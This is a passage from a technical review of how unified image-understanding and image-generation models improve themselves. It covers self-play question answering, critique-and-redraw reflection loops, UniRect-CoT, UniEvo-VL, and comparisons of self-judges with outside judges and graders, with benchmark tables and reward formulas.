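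where $S_{\text{fid}}$ measures how well the answers for the two images match. $S_{\text{cyc}}$ compares the caption with the new image and with a caption of that image, $S_{\text{div}}$ rewards variety among the three candidates, and $S_{\text{ctr}}$ penalises a "yes" where the expected answer is "no", or the reverse.

Both abilities improved on all three models:

| Model | MMMU | MMBench | GenEval | GenEval counting |
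|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o | 50.6 → 52.8 | 83.5 → 86.1 | 84 → 87 | 63 → 71 |
| BAGEL | 55.3 → 58.8 | 85.0 → 87.1 | 82 → 85 | 81 → 87 |
| VARGPT-v1.1 | 48.6 → 51.6 | 81.0 → 83.7 | 53 → 56 | 48 → 56 |

The gains in understanding come from the question-and-answer training. When Thawkar and colleagues trained only BLIP3-o's Generator, GenEval rose to 86 and understanding stayed the same, because the Solver has its own adapter. Training all the roles together raised GenEval by one more point. This fits their claim that a better Solver gives better rewards, but a one-point difference from a single random seed is weak evidence.

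### Why agreement is not correctness

Majority voting makes answers more accurate only if the model is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of seven independent attempts is right with a probability of 0.6. The majority is then right 71% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 29% of the time, and rewarding agreement makes the model worse.

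The seven attempts aren't independent either. The same model examines the same image, and only the opening instruction changes, so a fault in its perception will probably affect every answer. BAGEL counted three giraffes in a picture of four, round after round, and those answers would have received the highest possible agreement score.

Thawkar and colleagues found this problem in their own diagnostics. Disagreement was close to zero both when the Solver was consistently right and when it was consistently wrong. Token entropy was clearly higher in the consistently wrong cases, which helps tell the two apart, but only the Proposer's reward uses it. High entropy encourages the Proposer to ask more questions of that kind, while the Solver still earns its reward by agreeing with the majority, even if the majority is wrong.

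The generation reward has a similar weakness. Each question's score gives 0.7 weight to matching the expected answer and 0.3 to the Solver's agreement with itself, so an image that clearly shows the wrong thing can still earn 0.3. The expected answers may also be wrong, because they come from the Solver's reading of the real image.

Since understanding improved on tests with human-labelled answers, the majority was probably right more often than not. Some of the gain may also come from the format of the answers. The Solver's instructions require answers of one to five words, which suits tests that are scored on a short, exact answer.

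In *Dreaming in Flow*, Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026) have a model draw an image from a prompt, then twice caption the latest image and redraw it from the caption. Training then encourages the understanding branch to accept the same statements about all three images. They point out that a model could achieve this consistency by responding to every image in much the same way, so they add a term that keeps unrelated images apart. They also subtract the score that a statement gets when the model has no image, which reduces the effect of language habits. Neither step catches a misreading that persists through every redrawing.

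For some images, a program can provide a check that doesn't share the model's errors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of BAGEL to draw charts. Fixed rules choose what kinds of chart to practise, giving more weight to requirements that the model's latest drawings failed to meet. The model writes a plotting program for each chart, and running the program produces the image and an exact record of its contents. Software then compares the record with the chart's specification, and only charts that pass become training images.

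One round of this raised the share of requirements met from 45.7% to 54.3%. For comparison, the researchers had the model draw two images for each of the same requests and trained it on whichever its understanding branch scored higher, which gained only half a point. The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-judgement, since picking one of two images can't help when both are wrong, and this model usually drew charts badly. The choice of tasks also mattered, as training on verified charts spread evenly over all types reached 51.5%. The approach only works for images that a program can draw exactly, which excludes most of what people ask image generators for.

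### What "no external supervision" leaves out

Thawkar and colleagues compare 14 self-improving methods, including their own, and list nine as having no external supervision. Among the others, ILLUME and CoRL rely on curated data, UniGame uses labelled tasks, and SEER needs a proxy task with 300 samples. They list UniRL as using "no external image data".

By supervision they mean labels, human preferences and judges trained for the task. Han, Fang and colleagues apply a stricter standard in a similar table. They mark SRUM as depending on both an external model and external data, and RecA as depending on external data, although Thawkar and colleagues list both as unsupervised. Their own table isn't fully consistent, since it marks UniRL as free of external models while naming GPT-4o as the one it uses. It is more informative to list what each method takes from outside:

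| Method | Prompts or questions | Images | Outside models used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* | T2I-CompBench++ | The model's own | None |
| SRUM | T2I-CompBench | The model's own | Segment Anything, when training BAGEL |
| SUDER | T2I-CompBench | The model's own, plus JourneyDB and COCO | None |
| UAE | The model's own captions | 1,000 outside images | CLIP |
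| RecA | A fixed instruction | Outside images, some made by Midjourney and FLUX | None |
| *UniCorn* | The model's own, within ten handwritten categories | The model's own | None |
| *Ask, Solve, Generate* | The model's own, under handwritten rules | 10,000 outside images | Frozen similarity models for some backbones |
| *Dreaming in Flow* | A supplied set of prompts | The model's own | None |

UniCorn comes closest to doing without outside material, but its developers wrote its ten task categories by hand and so decided what the model should practise. The categories include counting, spatial layout, text and natural science, which T2I-CompBench, OneIG and WISE also test. Training on these skills is useful and legitimate, but it means the benchmarks give little idea of how the model would do on tasks outside the ten categories.

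The Proposer in *Ask, Solve, Generate* also follows detailed rules. Each question must avoid the main subject of the image, combine at least two of seven listed kinds of reasoning, and have one exact answer. Labelled data also influenced training through settings such as the reward weights, which Thawkar and colleagues chose by comparing results on the same benchmarks that they report. With BLIP3-o, lowering the weight on matching answers from 0.65 to 0.50 cut the GenEval gain from three points to one, so the published gains may be somewhat overstated.

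### Do self-made tasks stay varied?

A model that learns from a fixed set of images can only ask about what they contain. Li et al. (2026) argue that in earlier vision-language models that wrote their own questions, the distribution, quality and diversity of the collected images still limited what the model could learn. This objection applies equally to the 10,000 images in *Ask, Solve, Generate*.

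Replacing the real images with the model's own led to smaller gains. BLIP3-o's average on six understanding tests rose by 1.4 points instead of 2.2, and its GenEval score rose by one point instead of three. BAGEL showed the same pattern. Generated images may be less varied or less accurate than real ones, but the store of generated images also held only 500 at a time, and that limit alone could explain the difference.

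Han, Fang and colleagues claim that UniCorn's prompts are more diverse than those of earlier methods, but they don't report a measure of prompt diversity. Two features of the method could narrow the range of prompts. BAGEL selects the examples that guide later prompts, which can reinforce its existing preferences. The method also drops prompts whose best image scores below 7, which removes the tasks the model does worst on, at least when the Judge detects the failure.

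The images themselves became less varied after training, with BAGEL's diversity score on OneIG falling by about a fifth, from 0.251 to 0.203. Training on only the best of eight images could cause this, but so could following prompts more closely, which leaves less room for variation. GPT-4o has the best overall OneIG score in the paper's comparison and the lowest diversity, at 0.151. The supply of useful prompts doesn't seem to run out quickly, since UniCorn's TIIF score kept rising as the self-generated data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 samples.

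## Does criticising and redrawing an image improve it?

Reflection uses a model's judgement to revise a single image, whereas the methods described so far use it to change the model's weights. Reflection usually raises average scores, but it also makes some correct images wrong. The largest gains come from models trained for reflection, and so far that training has relied on critiques or rewards from outside the model.

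### One image through the loop

Fan and colleagues gave their trained version of BAGEL a prompt for a husky made of smoke, with blue eyes, floating in the air. The first image showed an ordinary dog with blue eyes. The understanding branch described the missing smoke and the failure to float, and gave an instruction to redraw the dog. The first two revisions left the image's score for matching the prompt at 0.60, and the critique barely changed. The third revision scored 1.00, and the loop ended because it had reached its limit of three revisions.

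In this case the critique was right, but the generator twice failed to carry it out. Other steps can fail too. With the four giraffes, the critique described a fault that wasn't there, and the revision damaged a correct image. A critique can also contain a factual error. For a prompt about the currency of the world's second largest economy, the model named the United States in its reasoning and drew dollars instead of Chinese yuan in all three revisions. The judge can also miss a fault, so that the loop stops with a bad image.

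An experiment by Fan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common these failures are. They had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, criticise images by the unmodified BAGEL, which then made up to three edits. Of 163 images that failed GenEval, GPT-5.5 approved 67 without asking for any change. BAGEL fixed 45 of the other 96. So even with a strong outside critic, about 40% of the failed images were never edited, and another 30% were edited without success.

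Some of the 67 may have been good images that GenEval wrongly failed, so a critic that disagrees with the benchmark may be right. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which people judged 96.7% of one commercial model's pictures correct, while GenEval passed only 82.1%.

Research on text-only models gave reason to doubt that unaided reflection would work. Methods such as Self-Refine prompted a language model to criticise and rewrite its own answer, but Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), found that this can lower accuracy when the model gets no outside feedback. According to Fan and colleagues, later work on SCoRe traced this failure to training on ready-made corrections, and had more success with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Early image systems mostly avoided the problem by using a separate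 critic. ReflectionFlow (2025), for example, used different models for criticism and generation, and was trained on examples that each contained a flawed image, a critique and a better image.

### Who writes the critique, and who supplies the reward

Four methods from 2026 come closer to running the critique-and-redraw loop within a single model, though to very different degrees. *UniRect-CoT* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. The model criticises and corrects its own image partway through generating it.

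In *Breaking Dual Bottlenecks*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Emu3.5, a unified model that predicts image tokens, to inspect and correct images on its own. In the pipeline that built the training data, Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger vision-language model, inspected the images as the "Analyzer", and Gemini-3-Pro-Image drew the corrections, with up to three attempts per image.

Fan and colleagues' method, UMM-Reflection, also starts from outside critiques, but its main stage rewards the model for its own critiques and revisions. UniEvo-VL instead trains the generator so that users no longer need the critique.

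| Method | Critiques in training | Training signal | Critiques in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRect-CoT | No training | No training | The model itself |
| *Breaking Dual Bottlenecks* | Qwen3-VL-235B, then the model itself | Human-checked examples, then scores from Qwen3-VL-235B | The model itself |
| UMM-Reflection | GPT-5.5, then the model itself | Examples from outside models, then GenEval's detectors | The model itself |
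| UniEvo-VL | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | A copy of the generator that receives a corrected prompt | None, or Qwen3-VL for an extra round |

None of the three trained methods uses the model's own judgements as the reward. Their results show that a unified model can learn to criticise and redraw images, but they don't test whether it can learn this from its own judgements.

### Correcting an image before it is finished

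UniRect-CoT intervenes early in a flow model's drawing process. At that point the image is mostly noise, so the understanding branch needs an estimate of the finished picture. The model's predicted velocity provides one:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t, y).$$

An exact velocity prediction would cancel the noise completely. In practice the estimate is rough, but Jiang and colleagues found that four models could judge such estimates quite accurately well before the last step.

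Suppose the prompt asks for four vases and the estimate shows five. The understanding branch notes the extra vase and writes a description $c$ of what the picture should show. The method then measures how improbable that description is, given the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_t) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\big(c_i \mid c_{<i},\, \hat{x}_0(x_t)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the description. The loss is SUDER's image reward with the sign reversed and the corrected description in place of the prompt. SUDER uses its reward to train the model, whereas UniRect-CoT keeps the weights fixed and changes the noisy image $x_t$ in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this three times at each of steps 5 to 10 of 50. It then keeps whichever of the four versions, including the unaltered one, makes the user's original prompt most probable.

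| Model | GenEval before | GenEval after | DPG-Bench before | DPG-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusFlow | 53.0 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 75.2 |
| OpenUni, trained with RecA | 72.4 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| BAGEL | 77.6 | 80.4 | 85.0 | 85.9 |

BAGEL's counting score rose from 74.3 to 81.9, while its position score fell by half a point. Each image took about 43 seconds instead of 25, which is 1.74 times as long. Two methods that redraw the whole image, Understanding-in-Generation and a prompt-refinement method called TiR, scored 78.1 and 79.8 in the same tests and took longer.

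The critique accounts for slightly less than half of BAGEL's gain. When Jiang and colleagues used the original prompt as the target instead of a corrected description, the score still reached 79.1. A longer description written without looking at the image scored lower, at 78.1, so the critique's benefit doesn't come from extra wording.

More correction does not always help. With five changes per step instead of three, BAGEL scored 79.2, and without the final selection it fell to 77.8, barely above its starting point. The selection criterion also matters. Picking the version that best matched the model's own critique gave 78.8, worse than the 79.7 achieved with no selection. Critiques seem useful for proposing changes but less reliable than the user's prompt for deciding whether to keep them. Jiang and colleagues ran these comparisons on GenEval, the benchmark that also supplies their main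 result, so the chosen settings may slightly inflate that result.

### Why copying good critiques is not enough

One way to teach a model reflection is to train it on good examples. Fan and colleagues built 29,529 of them, using GPT-5.5 to critique images produced by Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit. In 9,000 examples the first image was already right, in 8,645 it had a real fault that one or two edits fixed, and the rest built up a complex scene in stages. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, BAGEL followed the required format 95% of the time but scored only 72 on GenEval, compared with 77 for the unmodified model when prompted to inspect and edit its image three times. Forcing the fine-tuned model to make all three edits didn't help.

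Liu and colleagues had mixed results from training a model to imitate critiques and corrected images. To make the training examples, they had Emu3.5 draw an image and Qwen3-VL-235B check whether it followed the instruction, preserved what should stay unchanged, looked good and made physical sense. If it failed, Qwen wrote an analysis of the failure and a plan, and Gemini-3-Pro-Image tried to fix the image. After three failed attempts, the pipeline split the request into steps if it was too complex and otherwise discarded it. Two people checked every example, and 20,000 of the final 50,000 contained reflections. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the last critique and the successful image, but not on the failed images before it.

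This raised Emu3.5's score on KRIS-Bench, a test of image editing that requires knowledge and reasoning, from 73.75 to 79.16. Its GenEval score stayed at 0.86. In a comparison on 30,000 examples, the reflections mattered most for editing. Removing them from the full mixture lowered the KRIS-Bench score from 78.24 to 75.21, almost the same as with direct generation alone.

### Rewarding a whole sequence of revisions

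Reinforcement learning can train the model to write critiques that lead to better images. A critique's value is clear only after the generator has acted on it, sometimes several rounds later, so Fan and colleagues reward the whole sequence. The model draws one image and then produces 16 different sequences of critiques and revisions from it. Because all 16 start from the same image, no sequence can score higher because of a better first image. Each sequence gets a single GRPO advantage, which training applies to both its words and its drawing steps. Comparing 16 options separately at each of three rounds would take $16^3 = 4{,}096$ sequences per image.

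GenEval's detectors give every image a score $q$, which is 1 if the image passes and below 0.5 if it fails. The reward for a sequence can be written as

$$R = q_T + 0.3\,U + 0.3\,(U - u_{\max}) - 0.5\,D - 0.5\,S,$$

where $q_T$ is the final image's score, $U$ is the sum of all improvements between successive images, $u_{\max}$ is the largest single improvement, and $D$ is the sum of all losses. $S$ is 1 if the model stops on an image that fails, and otherwise 0. The third term gives extra credit for improving over several rounds.

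For the prompt "three kites", an image with four kites scores 0.33 and one with five scores 0.17. If the first revision goes from four kites to three and later ones keep three, the reward is $1 + 0.3 \times 0.67 = 1.20$. Other sequences compare as follows:

| Kites in successive images | Reward |
|---|---|
| 4, then stop | −0.17 |
| 4, 3, 4, 4 | 0.20 |
| 4, 5, 3, 3 | 1.17 |
| 4, 3, 3, 3 | 1.20 |
| 4, 3, 4, 3 | 1.27 |

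The last row appears to show a flaw in the reward formula. Fixing the image, breaking it and fixing it again scores higher than fixing it once and leaving it alone, because the second fix adds two bonuses of 0.3 and the damage subtracts only 0.5. The formula therefore gives the model little incentive to leave a good revision alone. The published results don't show that the model learned to break and refix images, which would be risky because a broken image may stay broken.

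BAGEL scored 84 on GenEval after 1,000 updates. The next table shows what happened to the 553 images, with counts calculated from the rates Fan and colleagues report.

| Version of BAGEL | Wrong at first | Fixed | Right at first | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, told to revise | 163 | 45 | 390 | 14 |
| After SFT | 170 | 35 | 383 | 25 |
| After reinforcement learning | 154 | 100 | 399 | 35 |

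After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model fixed 35 images but broke 25, which cancelled most of the benefit. After reinforcement learning, it fixed more than twice as many images as the unmodified model, but also broke more than twice as many good ones.

The repairs came from better instructions rather than a better ability to recognise faulty images. Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from BAGEL's internal features whether an image would pass GenEval. It ranked a passing image above a failing one about 80% of the time before any training of BAGEL on this task, and about 82% afterwards. When they changed only the instruction text and kept the image, generator and noise fixed, instructions from the fine-tuned model repaired 21.4% of failing images, and instructions from the model after reinforcement learning repaired 48.4%. A rule-written instruction that listed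 every requirement repaired 27.6%, so the model had apparently learned which wording its own generator would follow. Training the text side alone gave a GenEval score of 78, and training the image side alone gave 73, so both had to change to reach 84.

Much of this ability was present but unreliable at the start of reinforcement learning. A single sequence fixed a failing image 23% of the time, but at least one of 16 sequences succeeded for 78% of images. By the second half of training, single sequences succeeded 70% of the time.

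The GenEval score of 84 partly reflects training for that benchmark, because its detectors supplied the reward. The results on other benchmarks are more convincing. On WISE, the unmodified model scored 55, or 61 with three rounds of revision, and the trained model scored 74. On T2I-CompBench++, the corresponding scores were 49, 52 and 55. Revision did not improve accuracy in GenEval's counting category, which stayed at 67.5% even though counting prompts made up almost a quarter of the training set.

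### What extra rounds add, and when to stop

The first revision raised the trained BAGEL's GenEval score by about 9 points, and the second and third together added only about 2 more. The fine-tuned model improved less, and its score levelled off after one round.

The trained model nevertheless used all three revisions on every prompt, even when its first image was correct, which explains some of the damage. Its accuracy on single objects, the easiest category, fell from 100% to 95%. If it had stopped whenever its first image was correct and repaired the others as well as it did, it would have kept 35 more correct images, adding about 6 points to its score.

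Fan and colleagues tried to train the model to stop editing correct images by adding a bonus for stopping on one and a penalty for editing one. The model then stopped too readily, and its score after 500 updates was 79 instead of 82. In 112 of its 116 final failures, it had accepted a bad image as finished. Because the model judged its own images so leniently, needless editing did less harm than stopping early.

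Liu and colleagues had more success in saving effort. Qwen3-VL-235B scored the final image and the reasoning, and any sequence that scored within 0.05 of the best in its group received a bonus. The bonus was the number of images in the shortest of these near-best sequences divided by the number in the sequence being scored. If one sequence scores 0.90 with a single image and another scores 0.94 with three, the bonuses raise them to 1.90 and 1.27. The average number of images per request fell from 2.45 after SFT to 1.56, while the KRIS-Bench score rose to 80.18 and the GenEval score to 0.89. Without the bonus, the model drew 2.73 images on average for nearly identical scores. Emu3.5 started from a higher GenEval score than BAGEL, which may make stopping early safer. The averages don't show how often a revision made a good image worse.

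### Redraw one image, or draw four and choose?

An alternative to redrawing an image is to generate several independently and let the model pick one. In the test by Fan and colleagues described earlier, picking from four images scored 80 on GenEval, while three rounds of trained reflection, which also produce four images, scored 84. Jiang and colleagues likewise report that UniRect-CoT scored higher than every best-of-several setting they tried, and took less time.

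Selection did worse than reflection mainly because the model chose badly among its own images. The unmodified BAGEL drew four images per prompt, and at least one passed for 491 of the 553 prompts, so a perfect selector would have scored 89%, compared with 84% for reflection. Training the model to reflect did not make it a better selector. The original understanding branch picked a correct image for 437 prompts and the trained one for 440, and the trained one still strongly favoured images in the first and third positions.

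Redrawing can produce a correct image when all the independent attempts are wrong, which selection can't do. On the 62 prompts where all four independent images failed, the trained loop produced a correct image 60% of the time, compared with 12% after SFT alone. The compute comparison slightly favours reflection because it counts only images, and the loop also writes three critiques, while selection requires only one short answer.

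### Training so that the critique is no longer needed

Critiquing an image can take much longer than drawing it. With Qwen-Image-2512, an openly released image generator, Wu and colleagues measured 4.1 seconds per prompt for direct generation and 50.6 seconds with one round of reflection. The critique took nearly 40 of those seconds. UniEvo-VL is meant to give the same benefit as reflection while drawing the image only once.

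The generator first draws an image from the user's prompt $y$. A fixed Qwen3-VL model inspects it, and if it finds a fault, the system writes a revised prompt $\tilde{y}$ that stresses what went wrong, such as "exactly two cups". In the stricter version of the method, the generator redraws the image from $\tilde{y}$, and the example counts only if the critic accepts the result. Training then compares two predictions at the same noisy stage $x_j$ of the generator's own drawing:

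$$\mathcal{L}_j = \frac{(\Delta\sigma_j)^2}{2d}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_j, y) - v_{\bar\theta}(x_j, \tilde{y}) \big\|^2 .$$

The generator produces the first velocity from the original prompt. The second comes from the revised prompt, using weights $\bar\theta$, a slowly updated average of the generator's past weights. $\Delta\sigma_j$ is the size of the drawing step and $d$ is the number of values in $x_j$. As the loss falls, the generator learns to draw from the original prompt as it would have drawn from the revised one. The corrected image is not a training target. When the researchers tried SFT on such images, the generator quickly got worse.

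Qwen-Image contains an older Qwen vision-language model, which processes the prompt, but the critic is a separate model. The critic is therefore an external judge, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as self-evolution. The table gives results for the stricter version. GenEval2 scores run from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 1.

| Test | Original, direct | Original, one reflection | Trained, direct | Trained, one reflection |
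|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.848 |
| GenEval2 | 31.92 | 42.52 | 35.07 | 46.23 |
| Text in images | 0.769 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.803 |

On GenEval, training achieved about nine tenths of the gain from one reflection, in a twelfth of the time per image. On GenEval2, whose prompts combine more requirements, it achieved less than a third. Training on corrections for simple prompts may teach the model a general skill, such as placing objects correctly, but an image for a prompt with ten requirements can go wrong in too many ways to anticipate. Using a stronger outside critic, GPT-5.6-Luna, raised the direct GenEval score to 0.882. Training also requires compute up front. The first 100 updates for GenEval took 105 GPU-hours, about 95% of which went to producing and checking examples.

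Wu and colleagues obtained a much larger gain with the newer Qwen-Image-2.1, whose direct score on GenEval2 rose from 13.3 to 40.4 on average over three runs. Most of this gain probably has little to do with criticism. In one run they replaced the critique with an ordinary prompt rewriter that never received an image, and the score still rose from 13.5 to 32.4, compared with 39.4 for training with critiques. About three quarters of the improvement thus came from learning to treat a short prompt like a detailed one. Dropping the requirement that the critic accept the redrawn image lowered the score by only 1.4 points in the same run.

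Despite these gains, average scores fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on prompts that the original Qwen-Image-2512 already handled fairly well. Some images also acquired muted colours and plain, pale backgrounds, which Wu and colleagues trace to feedback instructions that favoured realism. Training can therefore build a critic's stylistic biases into the weights along with its corrections, so a user who later turns the critic off will still get the pale backgrounds.

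## Is a model's own judgement a better guide than an outside judge's?

In the few direct comparisons, a model's own judgement has guided its training about as well as that of a larger outside model. The differences are mostly small or hard to interpret, and automated graders produced all the scores. Even if both worked equally well, self-judging would be more practical, because an outside judge is a second model to run and can pass its biases on to the generator.

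### Replacing the judge in SRUM

Jin and colleagues compared BAGEL's self-judge with outside judges on T2I-CompBench. They tried Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with and without the global score for layout. They also included RecA and UnifiedReward, a model built to score image understanding and generation. The gains in the table are over the untrained BAGEL with chain of thought, which scored 84.46.

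| Training signal | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, 7 billion parameters | 85.15 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion, no layout score | 85.53 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, no layout score | 85.78 | 1.32 |
| RecA | 86.45 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, with layout score | 87.52 | 3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion, with layout score | 88.01 | 3.55 |
| BAGEL's self-judge | 88.37 | 3.91 |

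The self-judge scored highest, but by only 0.36 points. Including the layout score added 1.74 points with the smaller Qwen and 2.48 with the larger, so the kind of score mattered much more than which model gave it. Jin and colleagues similarly credit SRUM's success to its combination of global and local scores rather than to the size of the judge. UnifiedReward's low score is weak evidence about its quality as a judge, because they describe that baseline as reinforcement learning, which means its training method differed too.

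The ranking also depends on whether the models trained by outside judges used chain of thought, which the paper doesn't state. SRUM scored 88.37 with chain of thought and 86.55 without. If the other models drew their images directly, the fair comparison is with 86.55, and both Qwen judges with layout scores beat the self-judge. The researchers probably used chain of thought throughout.

To explain the self-judge's lead, Jin and colleagues compared both kinds of judge with the final evaluator on a set of saved images. The self-judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the evaluator's, compared with 0.43 for an unnamed external judge. On a measure of how well each judge separated images to accept from images to reject, the self-judge scored 0.67 and the external judge −0.31. They don't define this measure, but a negative value would normally mean that the external judge accepted worse images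 than it rejected. That is hard to reconcile with its positive correlation or with the gains of more than 3 points from Qwen's scores.

### When a larger model builds the training data

For a variant called UniCorn*, Han, Fang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B instead of BAGEL to construct the training data, including the prompts as well as the judgements. BAGEL presumably still generated the images, because Qwen3-VL only outputs text.

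| Test | BAGEL | UniCorn | UniCorn* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF, average of short and long prompts | 71.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| WISE | 50.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| OneIG | 36.1 | 42.6 | 44.9 |
| UniCycle, hard score | 36.6 | 46.5 | 40.0 |
| UniCycle, soft score | 58.2 | 66.6 | 58.6 |

The larger model's data gave better results on two of the three image benchmarks. Its lead on OneIG was about a third the size of UniCorn's own gain there. Han, Fang and colleagues nevertheless describe diminishing returns, because the stronger model also raised costs and training time.

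On UniCycle, UniCorn* scored 6.5 points below UniCorn, and its soft score barely exceeded the untrained BAGEL's. Han, Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that self-play coordinates understanding and generation better than outside supervision does. But a low UniCycle score can come from either poor generation or poor understanding.

TIIF and UniCycle draw on the same collection of prompts, but on TIIF an outside model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judges the images. It rated UniCorn* slightly higher than UniCorn. If UniCorn* drew much less faithful images, its TIIF score should have been lower. UniCorn* therefore probably scores lower on UniCycle mostly because of how it reads its images, although the two tests differ in their scoring rules and exact prompts.

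UniCorn may have become better at reading images in general, or its captioning examples may have made its two branches consistent only with each other, so that it recovers the prompt even from an image that doesn't match it. Having an outside model answer the UniCycle questions about both sets of images would be a useful check, but Han, Fang and colleagues report no such test.

### A stronger critic for the same generator

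Wu and colleagues compared two outside critics, so their experiments test whether a more capable critic teaches better, not how well a model would do as its own critic. Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) and GPT-5.6-Luna each criticised images by Qwen-Image-2512. In the main comparison, training used the revised prompts without first checking the redrawn images. The last column shows the stricter method, in which Qwen3-VL also checks the redrawn images.

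| Test | Original | Qwen critic | Luna critic | Qwen critic, images checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.747 | 0.808 | 0.882 | 0.818 |
| GenEval2 | 32.58 | 32.37 | 35.53 | 35.07 |
| GenEval2, requirements met according to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.69% | 82.24% | 83.18% | 82.75% |
| Text in images | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.775 | 0.790 |

Without the check, Luna's feedback gave better results than Qwen's on every test. On GenEval, its advantage was largest for positioning objects. Gemini rated the original generator 6.85 out of 10 on this skill, compared with 8.79 after training with Qwen's feedback and 9.88 with Luna's. On GenEval2, Luna's feedback raised the ratings for two objects and for colour by about a point each, while Qwen's raised them by less than 0.4. Neither critic improved positions or attributes much on these harder prompts, so a stronger critic doesn't help equally with every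 skill.

The training settings weren't fully matched. On GenEval2 and the text test, the Qwen runs accumulated gradients over two steps for each update, while the Luna runs used one. The paper's table of settings for this comparison omits Luna's GenEval run.

Checking the redrawn images brought the Qwen critic close to Luna on GenEval2 and ahead of it on text. A weaker critic might do nearly as well if its corrections are checked before training. However, the stricter GenEval2 run also used three times the learning rate and one image per prompt instead of eight. When Wu and colleagues matched the settings on the newer Qwen-Image-2.1, the check added only 1.4 points, so the other changes may explain part of the GenEval2 improvement.

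### Why a smaller self-judge might teach better

One possible reason is that a self-judge's feedback fits what the generator can represent. An outside judge may distinguish two fabrics that BAGEL represents identically, and scores that depend on that difference are effectively noise in BAGEL's training. BAGEL's own judge can only reward distinctions it can detect, and the generation expert has access to many of the same features.

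Han, Fang and colleagues suggest a related explanation for UniCorn. They suspect that a larger model's text is less predictable and therefore harder for BAGEL to learn from. This is plausible because UniCorn trains on the Judge's written reasons as well as on prompts and images. It can't explain SRUM's result, because SRUM's generator receives the judge's output only as numbers.

The reflection experiments by Fan and colleagues are better evidence that feedback should suit the generator. After reinforcement learning, BAGEL's own instructions repaired more images than rule-written ones did. But BAGEL's instructions did worse than the rule-written ones before that training, and the training rewards came from outside detectors, so a judge and a generator in the same model don't automatically work well together.

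Chance may explain the SRUM result just as well. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Han, Fang and colleagues report repeated runs of the judge comparison. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, GenEval2 scores for the same untrained Qwen-Image-2512 ranged from 31.92 to 32.97. Scores from their three training runs of Qwen-Image-2.1 had a standard deviation of 0.9 points at the final update and 3.3 points at an earlier one. GenEval2 scores probably vary more than T2I-CompBench scores because a single missed requirement can sharply lower an image's score. Even so, a lead of 0.36 points in one run could easily be due to chance.

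The settings may also have favoured the self-judge. SRUM weights each region of an image by $\alpha R + \lambda$, and Jin and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.5$ in tests with BAGEL's own scores. Suppose an image has a perfect layout, so $\alpha = 1$. If BAGEL gives a flawed object a score of −0.4 and a stricter outside judge gives it −0.8, the weights are

$$-0.4 + 0.5 = 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.8 + 0.5 = -0.30 .$$

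Training would teach the model to imitate the object in the first case and avoid it in the second, even if the two judges ranked all objects in the same order. A fair comparison would choose $\lambda$ separately for each judge and adapt the scoring instructions to each, since models respond differently to the same wording. Jin and colleagues report neither adjustment.

Outside signals have a clearer advantage when they are more reliable than the model. In the chart-drawing experiment, for example, software checks led to a far larger gain than self-judgement. Developers can also combine the two approaches by having an external judge score only a few training samples.

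### Who grades the finished images?

An evaluation becomes circular when the same model, or a closely related one, supplies both the training signal and the final grades. The generator may then learn to make images that those judges score highly, and the test will count this as better prompt-following. Jin and colleagues used the 32-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5-VL as their main graders. That choice should have helped the Qwen judges in their comparison, so it can't explain why BAGEL's self-judge did better.

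The same holds for the comparison of critics. GenEval2's standard scorer is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, from the same family as Wu and colleagues' weaker critic, but it gave a higher score to the generator trained with Luna's feedback than to the one trained with the weaker critic's. Gemini, which was not one of the critics, also scored the generator trained with Luna's feedback higher.

Circularity is a bigger concern for the size of a method's gains than for these rankings. Jin and colleagues therefore also scored six T2I-CompBench categories with conventional, specialised scorers. The table shows how many points SRUM added to BAGEL under each kind of scorer.

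| Category | Direct, Qwen | Direct, conventional | Chain of thought, Qwen | Chain of thought, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3.60 | 2.26 | 4.05 | 1.19 |
| Shape | 2.29 | 3.31 | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| Texture | 1.64 | 3.27 | 1.08 | 5.12 |
| Spatial relations | 5.40 | 2.25 | 7.22 | 2.23 |
| Non-spatial relations | 3.44 | 2.71 | 4.84 | 2.41 |
| Complex scenes | 5.37 | 1.31 | 5.21 | 0.86 |
| Average | 3.62 | 2.52 | 3.76 | 2.18 |

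SRUM improved the conventional scores in every category, with and without chain of thought, which is good evidence that it did more than produce images that Qwen scores highly. But the average gain was smaller than when Qwen was the judge, by about 30% without chain of thought and 40% with it. For example, the conventional colour score without chain of thought rose only from 70.62 to 72.88.

Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the limits of older models such as CLIP, which can miss how the words in a prompt relate to each other. That could explain the differences on spatial relations and complex scenes, but not why the conventional scorers measured larger gains than Qwen did for shape and texture.

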